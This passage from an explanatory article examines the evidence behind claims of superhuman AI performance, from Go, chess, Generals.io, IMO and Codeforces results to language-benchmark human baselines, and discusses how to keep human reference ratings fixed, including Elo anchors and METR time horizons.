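For the remaining defence, Tseng and colleagues built a professional-strength Go program on a different type of neural network. It also lost to ring attacks, which suggests that the original network design wasn't the cause. KataGo's developer offers an explanation in a comment below *Beyond the Board*. Go programs learn by playing themselves, and ring-shaped groups rarely occur in those games. Such fights can also develop in a huge number of ways, so learning to handle a few doesn't protect the program against the rest.

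Against the defences, attackers needed more training, and several won less often when the program searched more. But the attacker that won 81 percent of its games after the nine rounds had used less than 5 percent of the computing power that went into training its opponent.

In July 2026 the world's top-ranked Go player, Shin Jin-seo, won a three-game match against KataGo 2–1 (강, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, 2026). Shin started each game with a two-stone handicap, worth about 17 points according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). He had five hours of thinking time per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) explains that the organizers gave him these advantages because people can no longer compete with the best programs on even terms.

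The match is good evidence that KataGo remains stronger than the best person in ordinary play, even if the gap is smaller than some had assumed. It didn't test the ring weakness. In the second game Shin chose an opening that settled much of the board early, then protected his handicap lead. The newest network that Tseng and colleagues beat dates from May 2024, so their results don't show whether the 2026 version can still be beaten through the ring weakness.

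### Results between people and particular systems

Direct results are more dependable than a fitted rating when the field keeps changing. In the example with people and systems A and B, the human entry fell from first place to last, even though people beat A 70 percent of the time and lost to B 70 percent of the time throughout. A leaderboard could list these scores beside the human rating. With 100 games against a system, a human score of 70 percent has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, which is small enough to show that the rating was wrong when it predicted a human score of 78 percent against B.

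Each result needs a date, the exact version of the system and the conditions of play. If a leaderboard entered Shin's 2–1 win as three ordinary games, the score alone would imply that Shin's rating was about 120 points above KataGo's. A system's results against people remain correct after it is retired, but they apply only to that system and those players.

The operator should also separate players who know a system's weakness from those who don't. Suppose professionals score 2 percent against a Go program in ordinary play, and players who have learned the ring strategy score 90 percent. If each group plays half of the human games, the pooled human score is 46 percent, which is far from either group's score.

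## What claims of superhuman performance have rested on

The oldest evidence for superhuman play is a match against a named champion. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3½–2½ in 1997, and DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, 4–1 in 2016. The human opponent in each match was known and had every reason to try hard. The weakness was the small number of games. A player facing an exact equal, with no draws, would win at least four games out of five 19 percent of the time. Deep Blue's score implies a lead of about 58 Elo points, but after only six games the real lead could easily have been 200 points higher or lower. Later chess and Go programs removed the doubt by winning far more consistently.

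Poker needs much longer matches because luck decides so many hands. In 2017 the program Libratus beat four top professionals over 120,000 hands of a two-player form of the game. That was enough hands to rule out luck, but the result covers only those four players.

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, faced a much larger group. In 2019 it played on the game's public ladder, where software pairs players of similar rating, and ranked above 99.8 percent of them. On a ladder of 100,000 people, 200 would have been ahead of it. Its rank was evidence that it was better than nearly everyone who played ranked games, but not that it was better than the best individuals. In its paper, DeepMind claimed only "Grandmaster level", after the ladder's top league.

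### First on the Generals.io ladder

The claim in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) rests on a ladder record and results against the ladder's best players. Generals.io is an online strategy game with several thousand active players. In its one-against-one form, players move armies around a grid and try to capture each other's base, and each sees only their own territory and the squares next to it. The agent learned by playing itself for seven days on four graphics processors, with no human games to copy.

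From 8 April to 8 June 2026, the researchers ran one frozen version of the agent on the public ladder under two account names. Like human players, it could make one move per half-second turn. It took about 32 milliseconds to choose a move, so some of its advantage may come from speed.

Straka and colleagues define "superhuman" by four records taken together. The first is the site's weekly standings, where the agent led in all ten weeks that overlapped with the trial. The site rates players with a system related to TrueSkill and displays the ratings in stars. Frequent play raises the displayed rating, as it does on Microsoft's gaming service. The site also deducts about one star for each day of absence after the second. The agent's lead over the best other account ranged from 2.7 to 20.4 stars, so a rival who stayed away for five days could have lost as many stars as the narrowest lead. The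 agent also had two accounts, which gave it two chances at first place each week. The researchers treat the ten weeks as one continuous record rather than ten independent tests.

For the second record, they collected the 173,776 ranked games of the period and merged accounts known to belong to the same person. They then gave all 14,616 players the same starting rating and recalculated the ratings. The agent came first under all six settings they tried, three of which were Elo ratings with different K factors.

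To test how secure the agent's lead was, the researchers drew 62 days at random from the 62 days of games, allowing repeats, and recalculated the Elo ratings. They did this 20,000 times. The last two columns show how often another player matched or passed the agent.

| K | Recent games that a rating mainly reflects | Agent's lead | Another player rated as high (all players) | Another player rated as high (players with at least 100 games) |
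|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | About 40 | 154 | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| 20 | About 20 | 137 | 6% | 3% |
| 40 | About 10 | 156 | 25% | 11% |

At K = 40, there was a one-in-four chance that somebody else was rated at least as high. But a rating based on about ten games is very noisy, and a player on a good run can briefly overtake almost anyone, so the result is weak evidence that a better player existed.

K = 10 has a different problem, because it favours whoever has played most. The agent had 1,147 games, while no other player in the top ten had more than 403. At K = 10, a newcomer who deserves a rating of 2000 and plays only opponents rated 1800 would climb from 1500 to only about 1860 after 100 games. K = 20 is a reasonable compromise, and at that setting the agent's first place is fairly secure but not certain.

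The other three settings, which used the site's own type of rating, gave a 97.7 to 99.3 percent probability that the agent was better than all 571 players with at least 100 games. This calculation assumes that a player's skill is as well known after a month away as on the last day of play. When the researchers let the uncertainty grow during absences, the probability fell to between 65.4 and 72.2 percent. The agent still ranked first, but inactive players might have been better than their old results suggested. The researchers chose the rate of growth to fit the site's displayed ratings and could not check it against the site's code. Even so, this drop in probability is a more serious weakness than the result at K = 40, because an excellent player who rarely appears could refute a claim about the best human.

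The third record is the agent's own games. The agent won 946 of 1,147, or 82.5 percent. Of the 1,069 games against people, 249 were against a player called Mithraaaa and 130 against one called Kongbai, so the overall figure is a poor guide to the agent's chances against a randomly chosen player. The results by opponent strength are more useful. The agent won 88.4 percent of games against people rated below 80 stars and 69.6 percent against those rated 100 or more.

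Straka and colleagues also estimated how strong a person would have to be to win half their games against the agent. Using all the games against people, they got 132 stars, well above the best human opponent's 109. Using only games against people rated 90 or more, they got 123, with a range from 108 to 217. The results against strong players alone don't quite exclude the best human being as strong as the agent.

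The fourth record, direct results against the two highest-rated people, is the most convincing. The agent beat Mithraaaa, whom the game's community regards as the best player ever, 189–67, a margin that luck can't explain. It beat the other, shimatetsu, 32–18. If the two were equally good, the agent would do at least that well about 3 percent of the time, just under the usual 5 percent threshold. But eight of those 50 games took place in September, three months after the trial, and the agent won seven of them. During the trial the score was 25–17, and the agent would do at least that well against an equal player about 14 percent of the time, so the evidence that it is better than shimatetsu is only suggestive.

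Together, the records are good evidence that the agent was better than the best active individuals in ordinary play. Mithraaaa also had hundreds of games to look for a weakness, a better opportunity than Kasparov or Lee had. But nobody trained a program specifically to beat the agent, as researchers did to find the weakness in KataGo.

### Human baselines on language tests

Language researchers long relied on much weaker human references. Stanford HAI's *2021 AI Index Report* (2021), a yearly survey of the field from a Stanford University institute, describes how quickly AI systems reached human level on SuperGLUE. This was a set of ten English-language tests that researchers had built because systems had already outgrown its predecessor, GLUE. By 2023 the human baseline ranked 8th on SuperGLUE's leaderboard and 23rd on GLUE's. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning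 of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, examined where those human scores came from. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.)

SuperGLUE based its human scores for six of its ten tests on workers hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers practised on 30 examples of each test, and only those who scored at or above the median continued. Five workers then answered each of 100 questions, and the majority answer became the human answer. The other four baselines came from earlier papers that had used different methods. For example, the human score of 80 percent on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences was an average of individual annotators' scores, rather than the score of their majority answers.

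Whether a human baseline averages workers' scores or scores their majority answer can matter more than who the workers are. Suppose five workers are each right 80 percent of the time and err independently. Their average score is 80 percent, but their majority answer is right 94 percent of the time. A system that scores 90 percent would beat each worker but not the majority answer. Real workers tend to get the same questions wrong, so voting would help them less than this, but the average and majority scores are still different human baselines.

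On almost all the tests, people answered a small sample of the questions while the systems answered all of them. People scored 89.0 percent on a test of yes-or-no questions about short passages, and the best system scored 92.4. The human score is based on only 100 questions and has a margin of error of about 6 points, so sampling error alone could explain the system's 3.4-point lead.

Declerck and colleagues also suspect that poor pay kept human scores down. Workers for one of the earlier papers earned an average of $3.60 an hour, and systems beat them by almost five points. Workers for SQuAD 1.1, a separate test of finding answers in Wikipedia articles, earned $9 an hour and were advised to finish five questions in two minutes. The human score came from marking one worker's answer against the other workers' answers, so a sensible answer could count as a human error if the worker had highlighted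 a slightly different stretch of text.

Some of the official answers were wrong. One passage explained that shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, and the question asked whether it is bad to wash your hair with it. The official answer was yes. A system could get the point by picking up an accidental pattern in the data, while a careful reader would lose it. Systems could also benefit from overlap between their training data and the test. On another set of questions, one model's accuracy fell from 76 percent to below 2 percent when neither the question nor the answer had appeared in its training data.

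Declerck and colleagues concluded that there was no real evidence of superhuman language ability, but also that nobody had shown people to be better. The record scores belonged to specialized systems. The early 2023 version of ChatGPT scored 58 percent on a test of everyday cause and effect on which people scored 100. The researchers recommended training and paying the human participants properly, reporting who they were, publishing each person's answers and refreshing the questions periodically. They also wanted systems to explain their answers before anyone called them superhuman.

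Several later comparisons avoid some of these faults. The Remote Labor Index uses work by experienced freelancers and relies on human evaluators. Straka and colleagues published the replay of every rated game in their trial. Tests have also moved from questions that any fluent reader can answer to problems that most people can't solve, so the human baseline is now more often a skilled competitor than an anonymous worker.

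### Full marks at the Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gives contestants under the age of 20 six problems that require full proofs, with a maximum score of 42. In 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35. Five contestants had perfect scores that year, according to GMA Network. *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that in July 2026 dots-note-3.0, from the Chinese social media company RedNote, became the first AI model to score 42. Huawei's system, called Celia in English, also scored 42.

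Other systems soon matched them. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the problems to systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI. All four scored 42, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026).

AI systems now attempt the IMO under conditions much closer to the contestants'. Google DeepMind (2025) explains that its 2024 systems needed experts to translate the problems into a formal language, and then two to three days of computation. Its 2025 model worked from the official text and finished within the 4.5-hour time limit. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports that in 2026 the companies received the problems after the contestants had taken the exam, and also had a time limit. RedNote said that the rules forbade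 any human help and that the IMO's organizers graded the solutions.

钟 (2026), in *华为小艺AI以满分42分摘得IMO 2026金牌，AI智能体首次满分攻克国际数学奥赛*, describes Huawei's entry as an agent built for contests rather than a general model. It could use outside tools for symbolic calculation and geometric drawing, while human contestants work with pen, paper and simple drawing instruments.

The AI systems that got full marks at the 2026 IMO tied with seven of the 666 contestants and outscored the other 659. The maximum score is 42, so the IMO can't show that a system is better than the best contestants. Those contestants are also teenagers, and the result includes no comparison with professional mathematicians.

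Six problems are also a small sample. A system that solves 90 percent of such problems would solve all six about 53 percent of the time, and one that solves 80 percent would do so about 26 percent of the time. Several systems succeeded, so luck is an unlikely explanation for the overall result, but this doesn't show how reliable any one of them is.

### A rating for a contestant who never entered

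Programming contests don't have this kind of low ceiling, because each contestant also gets a rating. A model can be rated without entering a live contest. Quan and colleagues calculated models' Codeforces ratings from past contests, using the site's own judging system to run the models' code against hidden tests, as it does for people.

Each model had up to eight attempts at a problem, and failed attempts before a success lowered its score under the usual rules. The researchers told the models to write in C++, which suits contests because it runs fast. Without that instruction, nearly all the models used Python more than 95 percent of the time, and those tested in both languages did worse in Python.

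The researchers added up each model's points and inserted it into the contest's final ranking. If the model took place m, its rating for that contest is the value of r that satisfies

m = Σ 1/(1 + 10^((r − r_i)/400))

where r_i is the rating of human contestant i and the sum runs over all of them. Each term is the chance that this person would finish ahead of a competitor rated r. The sum falls as r rises, so a computer can quickly find the one rating that fits.

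If a model takes 20th place in a contest of 100 people all rated 1500, its rating r satisfies 20 = 100/(1 + 10^((r − 1500)/400)), which gives 1741. If it solves one more problem and rises to 10th, its rating is 1882. Such jumps explain why most models' ratings varied from contest to contest with a standard deviation of 300 to 500 points. Quan and colleagues averaged over 54 contests, which reduced the uncertainty to about 50 points. The models never joined the live contests, so they couldn't make the human ratings drift by taking points from contestants.

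An average rating can still hide how much a model's rating depends on its opponents. OpenAI's o1-mini, the best model the researchers tested in late 2024, had an overall rating of 1578. Its rating was 1197 in the hardest contests they used, which are open to everyone, and 1906 in one of the easier categories. More than half of the 54 contests came from one category of intermediate difficulty, where its rating was 1541. A different mix of contests would have given the same model a different overall rating.

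When a system beats everyone, the method can't measure by how much. In the example with 100 people rated 1500, first place gives a rating of 2298, whether the model won narrowly or solved problems that nobody else could. With 10,000 people at the same rating, first place gives 3100. A system that always wins would get a rating that depends on the number and strength of the people it beat. This limit matters more for today's models, which are far stronger than those of 2024.

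### The evidence compared

The table sets out what each kind of evidence can support, and what would overturn the claim.

| Evidence | Human reference | What it supports | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match against a champion (Deep Blue, AlphaGo, Libratus) | One or a few named experts | The system beat these people under the match conditions; with enough games, it is better than them | Defeat in a longer match, or by an expert who has prepared for this system |
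| Place on a public ladder (AlphaStar) | People who play ranked games | The system is better than a stated share of active players | A much lower place when stronger or inactive players take part |
| Ladder record and direct results against the best players (Generals.io agent) | 14,616 players, including 571 with at least 100 games, and the two highest-rated people | The system is better than the best active individuals in ordinary play | A person who beats it consistently, including one who has found a weakness |
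| Score above a benchmark's human baseline (SuperGLUE, SQuAD) | Paid workers, often on a sample of the questions | The system scored higher than these workers on this test | Well-trained and well-paid people who score higher on the same questions, or proof that the system relied on flaws in the data |
| Full marks in a contest (IMO 2026) | 666 contestants under 20, seven of them with full marks | The system matched the best contestants on these six problems | Failure on new problems of the same kind that the best contestants solve |
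| Rating calculated from past contests (Codeforces) | People who entered those contests | The system would have placed at about this level under the stated rules | A much lower rating in other contests, or with human limits on time and attempts |

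## Ways to keep a human reference point fixed

The human players used as the baseline for a superhuman claim improve, decline or stop playing. An operator who wants to repeat the comparison a year later needs a fixed reference, such as a standard for judging moves, a set of opponents, a panel of people or a set of tasks.

### Judging moves instead of results

A chess player's results, and therefore their rating, depend partly on whom they have played. *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (Regan and Haworth, 2011) instead rated players from their moves alone. To compare each player's choices with the best move available, it used Rybka 3, one of the strongest chess programs of its time, to value up to 50 legal moves in each position, measured in pawns.

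Losing a pawn matters less to a player who is already well ahead, so Regan and Haworth shrink such errors on a logarithmic scale. In a level position, a move that is one pawn worse than the best counts as an error of ln 2, or 0.69. If the player was two pawns ahead and is now one ahead, the error is ln 3 − ln 2, or 0.41.

If δ is the error of a given move and p₀ is the probability that the player chooses the best move, the probability p of choosing the given move is

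p = p₀^(1/y), where y = e^(−(δ/s)^c)

and the probabilities of all the moves must add up to 1. The two parameters describe the player. Sensitivity, s, is the ability to tell slightly worse moves from the best one, and a smaller s means a sharper eye. Consistency, c, is how reliably the player avoids bad moves, and a larger c means fewer of them.

Suppose a level position offers only two moves. With the values that Regan and Haworth fitted for players rated 1600 and 2700, the formula gives these chances of choosing the worse one:

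| How much worse the second move is | 1600 player chooses it | 2700 player chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 pawn | 37% | 32% |
| 1 pawn | 21% | 10% |

A single decision, especially a close one, is weak evidence about a player, so each of the researchers' data sets contained at least 5,000 positions. For each set, they fitted s and c to how often players chose the best move, the second-best and so on. Because c varied little, they then made it a linear function of the players' rating and fitted only s.

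Regan, Macieja and Haworth, in *Understanding Distributions of Chess Performances*, turned the two parameters into one number. They calculated the average error, e, that a player with a given s and c would be expected to make over one fixed collection of positions. A straight line fitted to players of known rating then gives

intrinsic rating = 3571 − 15,413 × e

An expected error of 0.0624 pawns corresponds to an intrinsic rating of 2609, and each additional hundredth of a pawn lowers the rating by about 154 points. The formula doesn't use the opponents' ratings, so if this year's visitors to a games site choose better moves than last year's, their intrinsic rating rises regardless of how the pool's rating points have changed.

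### Thirty years of chess moves

To test whether ratings had inflated, Regan and Haworth collected games from three periods in which both players were rated close to the same round number, such as 2500. If they had, players rated 2500 in the 1970s should have chosen better moves than players with the same rating thirty years later. The analysis covered more than 6,000 games, each taking six to eight hours on a single processor core. The table shows the intrinsic ratings that Regan, Macieja and Haworth later calculated from these games.

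| Published rating | 1976–1979 | 1991–1994 | 2006–2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2700 | – | 2659 | 2698 |
| 2600 | 2609 | 2609 | 2589 |
| 2500 | 2547 | 2537 | 2528 |
| 2400 | 2406 | 2406 | 2435 |
| 2300 | 2257 | 2248 | 2304 |
| 2200 | – | 2173 | 2192 |

Later players rated 2500 and 2600 played about 20 points worse than players with the same ratings in the 1970s, which would indicate slight inflation. Those rated 2300 played 47 points better, which would indicate deflation. The researchers treat the last digit of these figures as meaningless and conclude that there was little or no inflation. On this evidence, the many players now rated above 2700 earned their ratings by playing better.

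Regan and colleagues also measured the average error in nearly every major tournament and grouped the tournaments by the players' average rating. For a given average rating, the errors stayed roughly constant over the years. In the strongest groups they fell somewhat after 1990, which suggests mild deflation. Average error is a cruder measure than the intrinsic rating, because sharp, complicated games produce more mistakes at any level of skill.

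Their argument from the number of masters is weaker. They fitted an S-shaped growth curve to the number of players rated at least 2203 and found that the number should level off at about 22,250, with no need to assume inflation. The number did stop growing, but Sonas took that as a sign of deflation.

These findings are compatible with the deflation among weaker players, because the researchers had no early data on the range where it later appeared. They found enough games only between 2300 and 2600 for the 1970s, and only down to 2200 for the early 1990s. In *Should These Quantities Be Linear?*, Regan later studied games by players rated as low as 1000. Above 2000, the share of moves that matched the program's first choice rose in a straight line with rating. Players rated 1000 matched it about as often as the line predicts for players rated nearly 1400, which is where FIDE's correction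 later put them. A related measure put them at about 1335. Sonas had used game results and Regan used moves, so their agreement is good evidence that ratings in the lower part of the list had deflated.

### The limits of judging moves

An intrinsic rating based on a single event is very noisy. At the 1993 Linares tournament, Kasparov's intrinsic rating was 2813 and Karpov's was 2569. A year later, Kasparov's was 2481 and Karpov's was 2917. Both were among the best players in history throughout, so a site would need many more games than one tournament provides to show that its visitors had improved.

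The choice of games also affects the rating. Regan and colleagues analysed 220 games from the 2011 Canadian Open to see whether FIDE underrated Canadian players, who had few chances to play in FIDE-rated events. The 21 players with enough games against strong opposition had an average FIDE rating of 2412. Their intrinsic rating was 2557 across all their games, but only 2459 in games against opponents rated 2400 or more. The apparent underrating is 145 points or 47, depending on which games are counted. A possible reason is that weak opponents set easier problems. The researchers acknowledge that their model measures how players handle the problems they face, and that it may also need to measure the problems they create for their opponents.

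The method also needs a judge that is clearly stronger than the players. At the setting used in 2011, Rybka played at a rating of roughly 2650 to 2700, so its evaluations of the best grandmasters' moves were open to doubt. The problem is worse for an AI system that is stronger than the judge, because the system's best moves may count as errors. Regan notes that even the top programs agree on the first-choice move only 75 to 80 percent of the time.

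Regan and Haworth expect the approach to work wherever the options have well-defined values, as in games like Go and backgammon. In a negotiation game, however, no existing program can measure how much worse one sentence was than another.

### Opponents that never change

An operator can instead keep a few frozen programs in the pool as anchors. Any change in their ratings then comes from the pool or from chance.

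Game Arena's chess lists show why a fixed reference point is needed. They set the lowest-rated model at zero, and that model can change between lists. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026) gives Gemini 4 Carbon a rating of 1648, while Gemini 3 Pro Preview had 1325 on the earlier list. Part of the 323-point difference may come from a change in the model at zero.

Suppose a games site has four frozen chess programs.

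| Program | January rating | December rating | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1200 | 1170 | −30 |
| Q | 1500 | 1475 | −25 |
| R | 1800 | 1765 | −35 |
| T | 1650 | 1560 | −90 |

The programs P, Q and R have lost an average of 30 points without playing any worse, so the operator adds 30 to every December rating. If the human entry fell from 1500 to 1490 over the year, its corrected rating is 1520. The people improved by 20 points relative to the programs, even though their published rating fell by 10.

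The operator should investigate T before using it. If T had moved to a slower server and could examine fewer positions in its allotted time, it was a weaker opponent in December, and the operator should drop it from the calculation. Including it would change the average shift to −45 and raise the corrected human rating from 1520 to 1535. If the operator finds no cause, publishing both ratings would be better than choosing the more convenient one.

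T's result may be due to chance if each program played few games. With 100 games per program in each period against evenly matched opponents, chance alone makes each change uncertain by about 100 points. The average of the other three changes is uncertain by 57 points, too much for a correction of 30. With 10,000 games per program in each period, the uncertainty falls to about 10 points for each change and 6 for the average. Programs can easily play that many games, but some must be against people, or the correction may miss a shift that affects only the human part of the pool.

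Adding a constant corrects a shift but not a stretch. Suppose the programs at 1200, 1500 and 1800 had instead fallen to 1190, 1470 and 1750. The gaps between them have shrunk, so the conversion needs a slope as well:

January scale = 1200 + (December rating − 1190) × 600/560

A December rating of 1900 becomes 1961 on the January scale, whereas adding the average loss of 30 would give only 1930. The operator needs anchors across the whole range to notice this difference, and should be wary of converting ratings far above the strongest anchor. An AI system rated 2600 would score 99 percent against a program rated 1800, so a few lucky or unlucky games would change its estimated rating a lot.

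### When people learn the anchor's weaknesses

A frozen program can't adapt. If visitors share a trick that beats Q, Q will lose points even though its software is unchanged, and the human entry will gain points that reflect knowledge of Q rather than better chess. An operator with several anchors can see that Q has fallen further than the rest, but an operator with only one has nothing to compare it with. Developers who train their AIs against the anchors create the same problem for the AI ratings.

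Language models are harder to keep unchanged than chess programs, because a company can retire or alter a model that others reach only through its servers. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (Kargi and Salinas, 2026) raises this problem for AI judges, which many leaderboards use instead of human voters to compare two answers. On one such leaderboard, switching judges lowered Gemini 2.5's win rate against a fixed opponent from 79 percent to 49 percent and moved it from second place to eighth.

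Kargi and Salinas compared ratings from eight AI judges with ratings from human votes for 55 models. The judges mostly got the order right, but their ratings were off by an average of 28 to 63 Elo points, depending on the judge. They tended to rate strong models too high and weak ones too low, which stretched the scale. The main cause was that a narrow preference and an overwhelming one both counted as a full win. When the researchers converted scores into win probabilities instead, the average error fell to about 18 points. An operator who wants to state how far an AI system is from the human entry needs that kind of correction, even if the ranking looks sensible.

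People's finished work can also serve as a fixed opponent, as it does in the Remote Labor Index. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) enters stored human submissions in the same tournament as AI agents and has the same evaluator judge both. The same agent counts as a separate competitor at each token budget (tokens are the small pieces of text a model reads or writes). Fatigue and dropout can't affect the stored human work. But this approach only suits tasks that result in a finished product, and it excludes contests in which each side must respond to the other.

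### Rating people one at a time

A site can give each person a separate rating and publish the distribution. In the earlier example of a pool of two equal groups, readers would see half the people near 1200 and half near 1800 instead of a single rating in between. Each person would appear once, however many games they played.

The difficulty is the human time required. It takes about 100 games against evenly matched opponents to measure one person's rating to within 70 points. Measuring 200 people with 15-minute games would take 5,000 hours, or $125,000 at $25 an hour. A site that relied on volunteers would pay less, but only its keenest visitors would play 100 games.

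When each person plays only a few games, the measured ratings are more spread out than the true ones. Suppose people's true ratings have a standard deviation of 300 points. If everyone plays only five games, luck adds an error with a standard deviation of about 160, and the measured ratings will have a standard deviation of about 340. The person at the top of the list will often be both good and lucky. Statisticians can remove much of this effect from the distribution as a whole, but not from a particular player's record.

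Individual ratings drift like any others, so the site still needs frozen opponents to compare one year's distribution with the next.

### Panels that age

Another option is to test the same people every year, which is more efficient than recruiting new ones. Suppose an operator tests 100 people with 50 games each, which takes 1,250 hours of play a year. If it recruits a new 100 the following year, the change in the average rating will be uncertain by more than 80 points, mostly because different people signed up. With the same 100 people, those differences cancel and the uncertainty from luck falls to about 14 points.

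The panel's membership will change from year to year. If a panel of 100 people averages 1500 and the 20 who leave average 1350, the remaining 80 average about 1538, although nobody has improved. The operator can avoid this error by comparing only the people who took part in both years, but that doesn't help if the people who stayed were also the ones who practised.

Comparing returning panel members with new recruits can help show the effect of practice. Suppose that in the second year the returning members average 1540 against the frozen opponents, while new recruits from the same population average 1500. The 40-point difference is due to practice or the loss of weaker members. An operator could replace a quarter of the panel each year and use the overlap to link one panel to the next, much as it would link two sets of anchors.

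People's abilities also change between tests. In India, the pandemic halted most officially rated chess, but many young players kept studying and playing online. In July 2023, Velpula Sarayu had a FIDE rating of 1845. Regan's rule of thumb for such players, based on the time since their last rating before the pandemic, put her at 2398, or at 2224 after an adjustment for teenage women. The rule has worked well for groups. At two large tournaments that month, the average ratings it gave were within 6 and 25 points of the averages estimated from the players' moves. A panel member's score from three years ago could be as outdated as Sarayu's rating.

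A panel that improves over time is still a valid baseline for the claim that a system outperforms people today, provided that people outside the panel are improving in the same way. An operator who wants a fixed standard should keep the panel's original results against frozen opponents and treat later tests as separate measurements.

### Test questions as opponents

The tasks can provide the fixed scale. *AGI-Elo* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) treats every test question as a competitor, and every match is between a model and a question. A model beats a question by answering it correctly, and a question that strong models get wrong receives a high rating. Models and questions all start at 1500 with a large uncertainty, and their ratings change after each match much as in chess. When scoring allows partial credit, the result of a match can be anything between 0 and 1.

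The researchers applied this to six sets of tests, including image recognition, programming and driving. In the largest, 20 models each classified 50,000 images, which gave one million matches. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, was rated 1586, and ConvNeXt-Large, a model from 2022, was rated 2035. The hardest image was rated 2390, so ConvNeXt-Large was 355 points short of an even chance of classifying it correctly. A 90 percent chance needs another 400 × log₁₀(0.9/0.1), or 382 points, which makes the gap about 736. The best models in the other tests were also hundreds of points short of mastering the hardest item.

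One human expert took part in the driving test, which asked for a safe path through 12,147 recorded traffic scenes. The expert was rated 21 points below the hardest scene, and the best AI model was rated 233 points below it. The two never competed directly, but both were rated on the same scenes, so their ratings can be compared, and the expert is 212 points ahead. One person's lead is not evidence about drivers in general, but the same design would work with hundreds of people, each rated separately.

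An operator would have to freeze the questions' ratings after the first round to keep such a scale fixed. Otherwise, stronger models would answer the questions correctly more often and push their ratings down, and the hardest image would no longer be rated 2390. Even frozen ratings fail if the answers leak into a model's training data.

Using a single difficulty rating also means assuming that people and AI systems find the same questions hard. Sun and colleagues defend the underlying assumption of transitivity by showing that the models' ratings and average scores rank them in nearly the same order. This is weak support, because ratings of this kind almost have to follow total scores when every model takes every test. Most of the models could fail a question that any child would find easy, and its high rating would then greatly overstate a person's achievement in solving it.

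### Tasks measured in working time

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which it is predicted to succeed half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The human times come from skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which reduces the influence of one very slow person.

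Each model attempts each task several times. METR then fits a curve to the results, in which the chance of success on a task that takes people time t is

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 4 hours and β is 1, the model should complete 80 percent of one-hour tasks, 50 percent of four-hour tasks and 20 percent of sixteen-hour tasks. The curve has the same shape as Elo's, with the logarithm of human working time in place of the opponent's rating. Adding new models doesn't change how long a task takes people, so this scale can't drift the way chess ratings do.

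Time horizons have grown fast. According to *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*, the horizon was two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and nearly two hours for o3. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. By then, few of the test tasks were still hard for the models. The 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR warned that its suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

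METR added much longer tasks for its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

Models did worse on tasks where success is a matter of judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. A horizon of one week therefore applies to tasks like those in the suite, and a model may fail at a much shorter task of another kind.

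### How firm are the hours?

People differ widely in how long they take to complete the same task. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that 80 percent of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, so a three-hour task could take one person an hour and another nine. When nobody has completed a task, a researcher estimates its length, and 80 percent of those estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. The longest tasks in the suite are probably shorter than their recorded times, because a task is more likely to rank among the longest if its recorded time is too high.

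Other choices matter as well. The table shows how METR's estimate for Opus 4.6, originally 12 hours, changes with the analysis.

| Change | Estimated 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Leave out tasks that are publicly available | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Correct for errors in the human times (very uncertain) | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Count every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Treat all tasks longer than 8 hours as 8-hour tasks | About 10 to 11 hours |

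Counting every attempt at a short task as a success raises the model's success rate but lowers its time horizon by three hours. A few failures on easy tasks give the fitted curve a gentle slope, so it stays high for long tasks too. Without those failures, the curve can drop more steeply and cross 50 percent at a shorter task length. METR considers the choice of tasks an even larger source of uncertainty, often shifting the horizon by a factor of two in either direction.

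A fixed scale of human time is also an imperfect measure of difficulty for an AI system. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Progress from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

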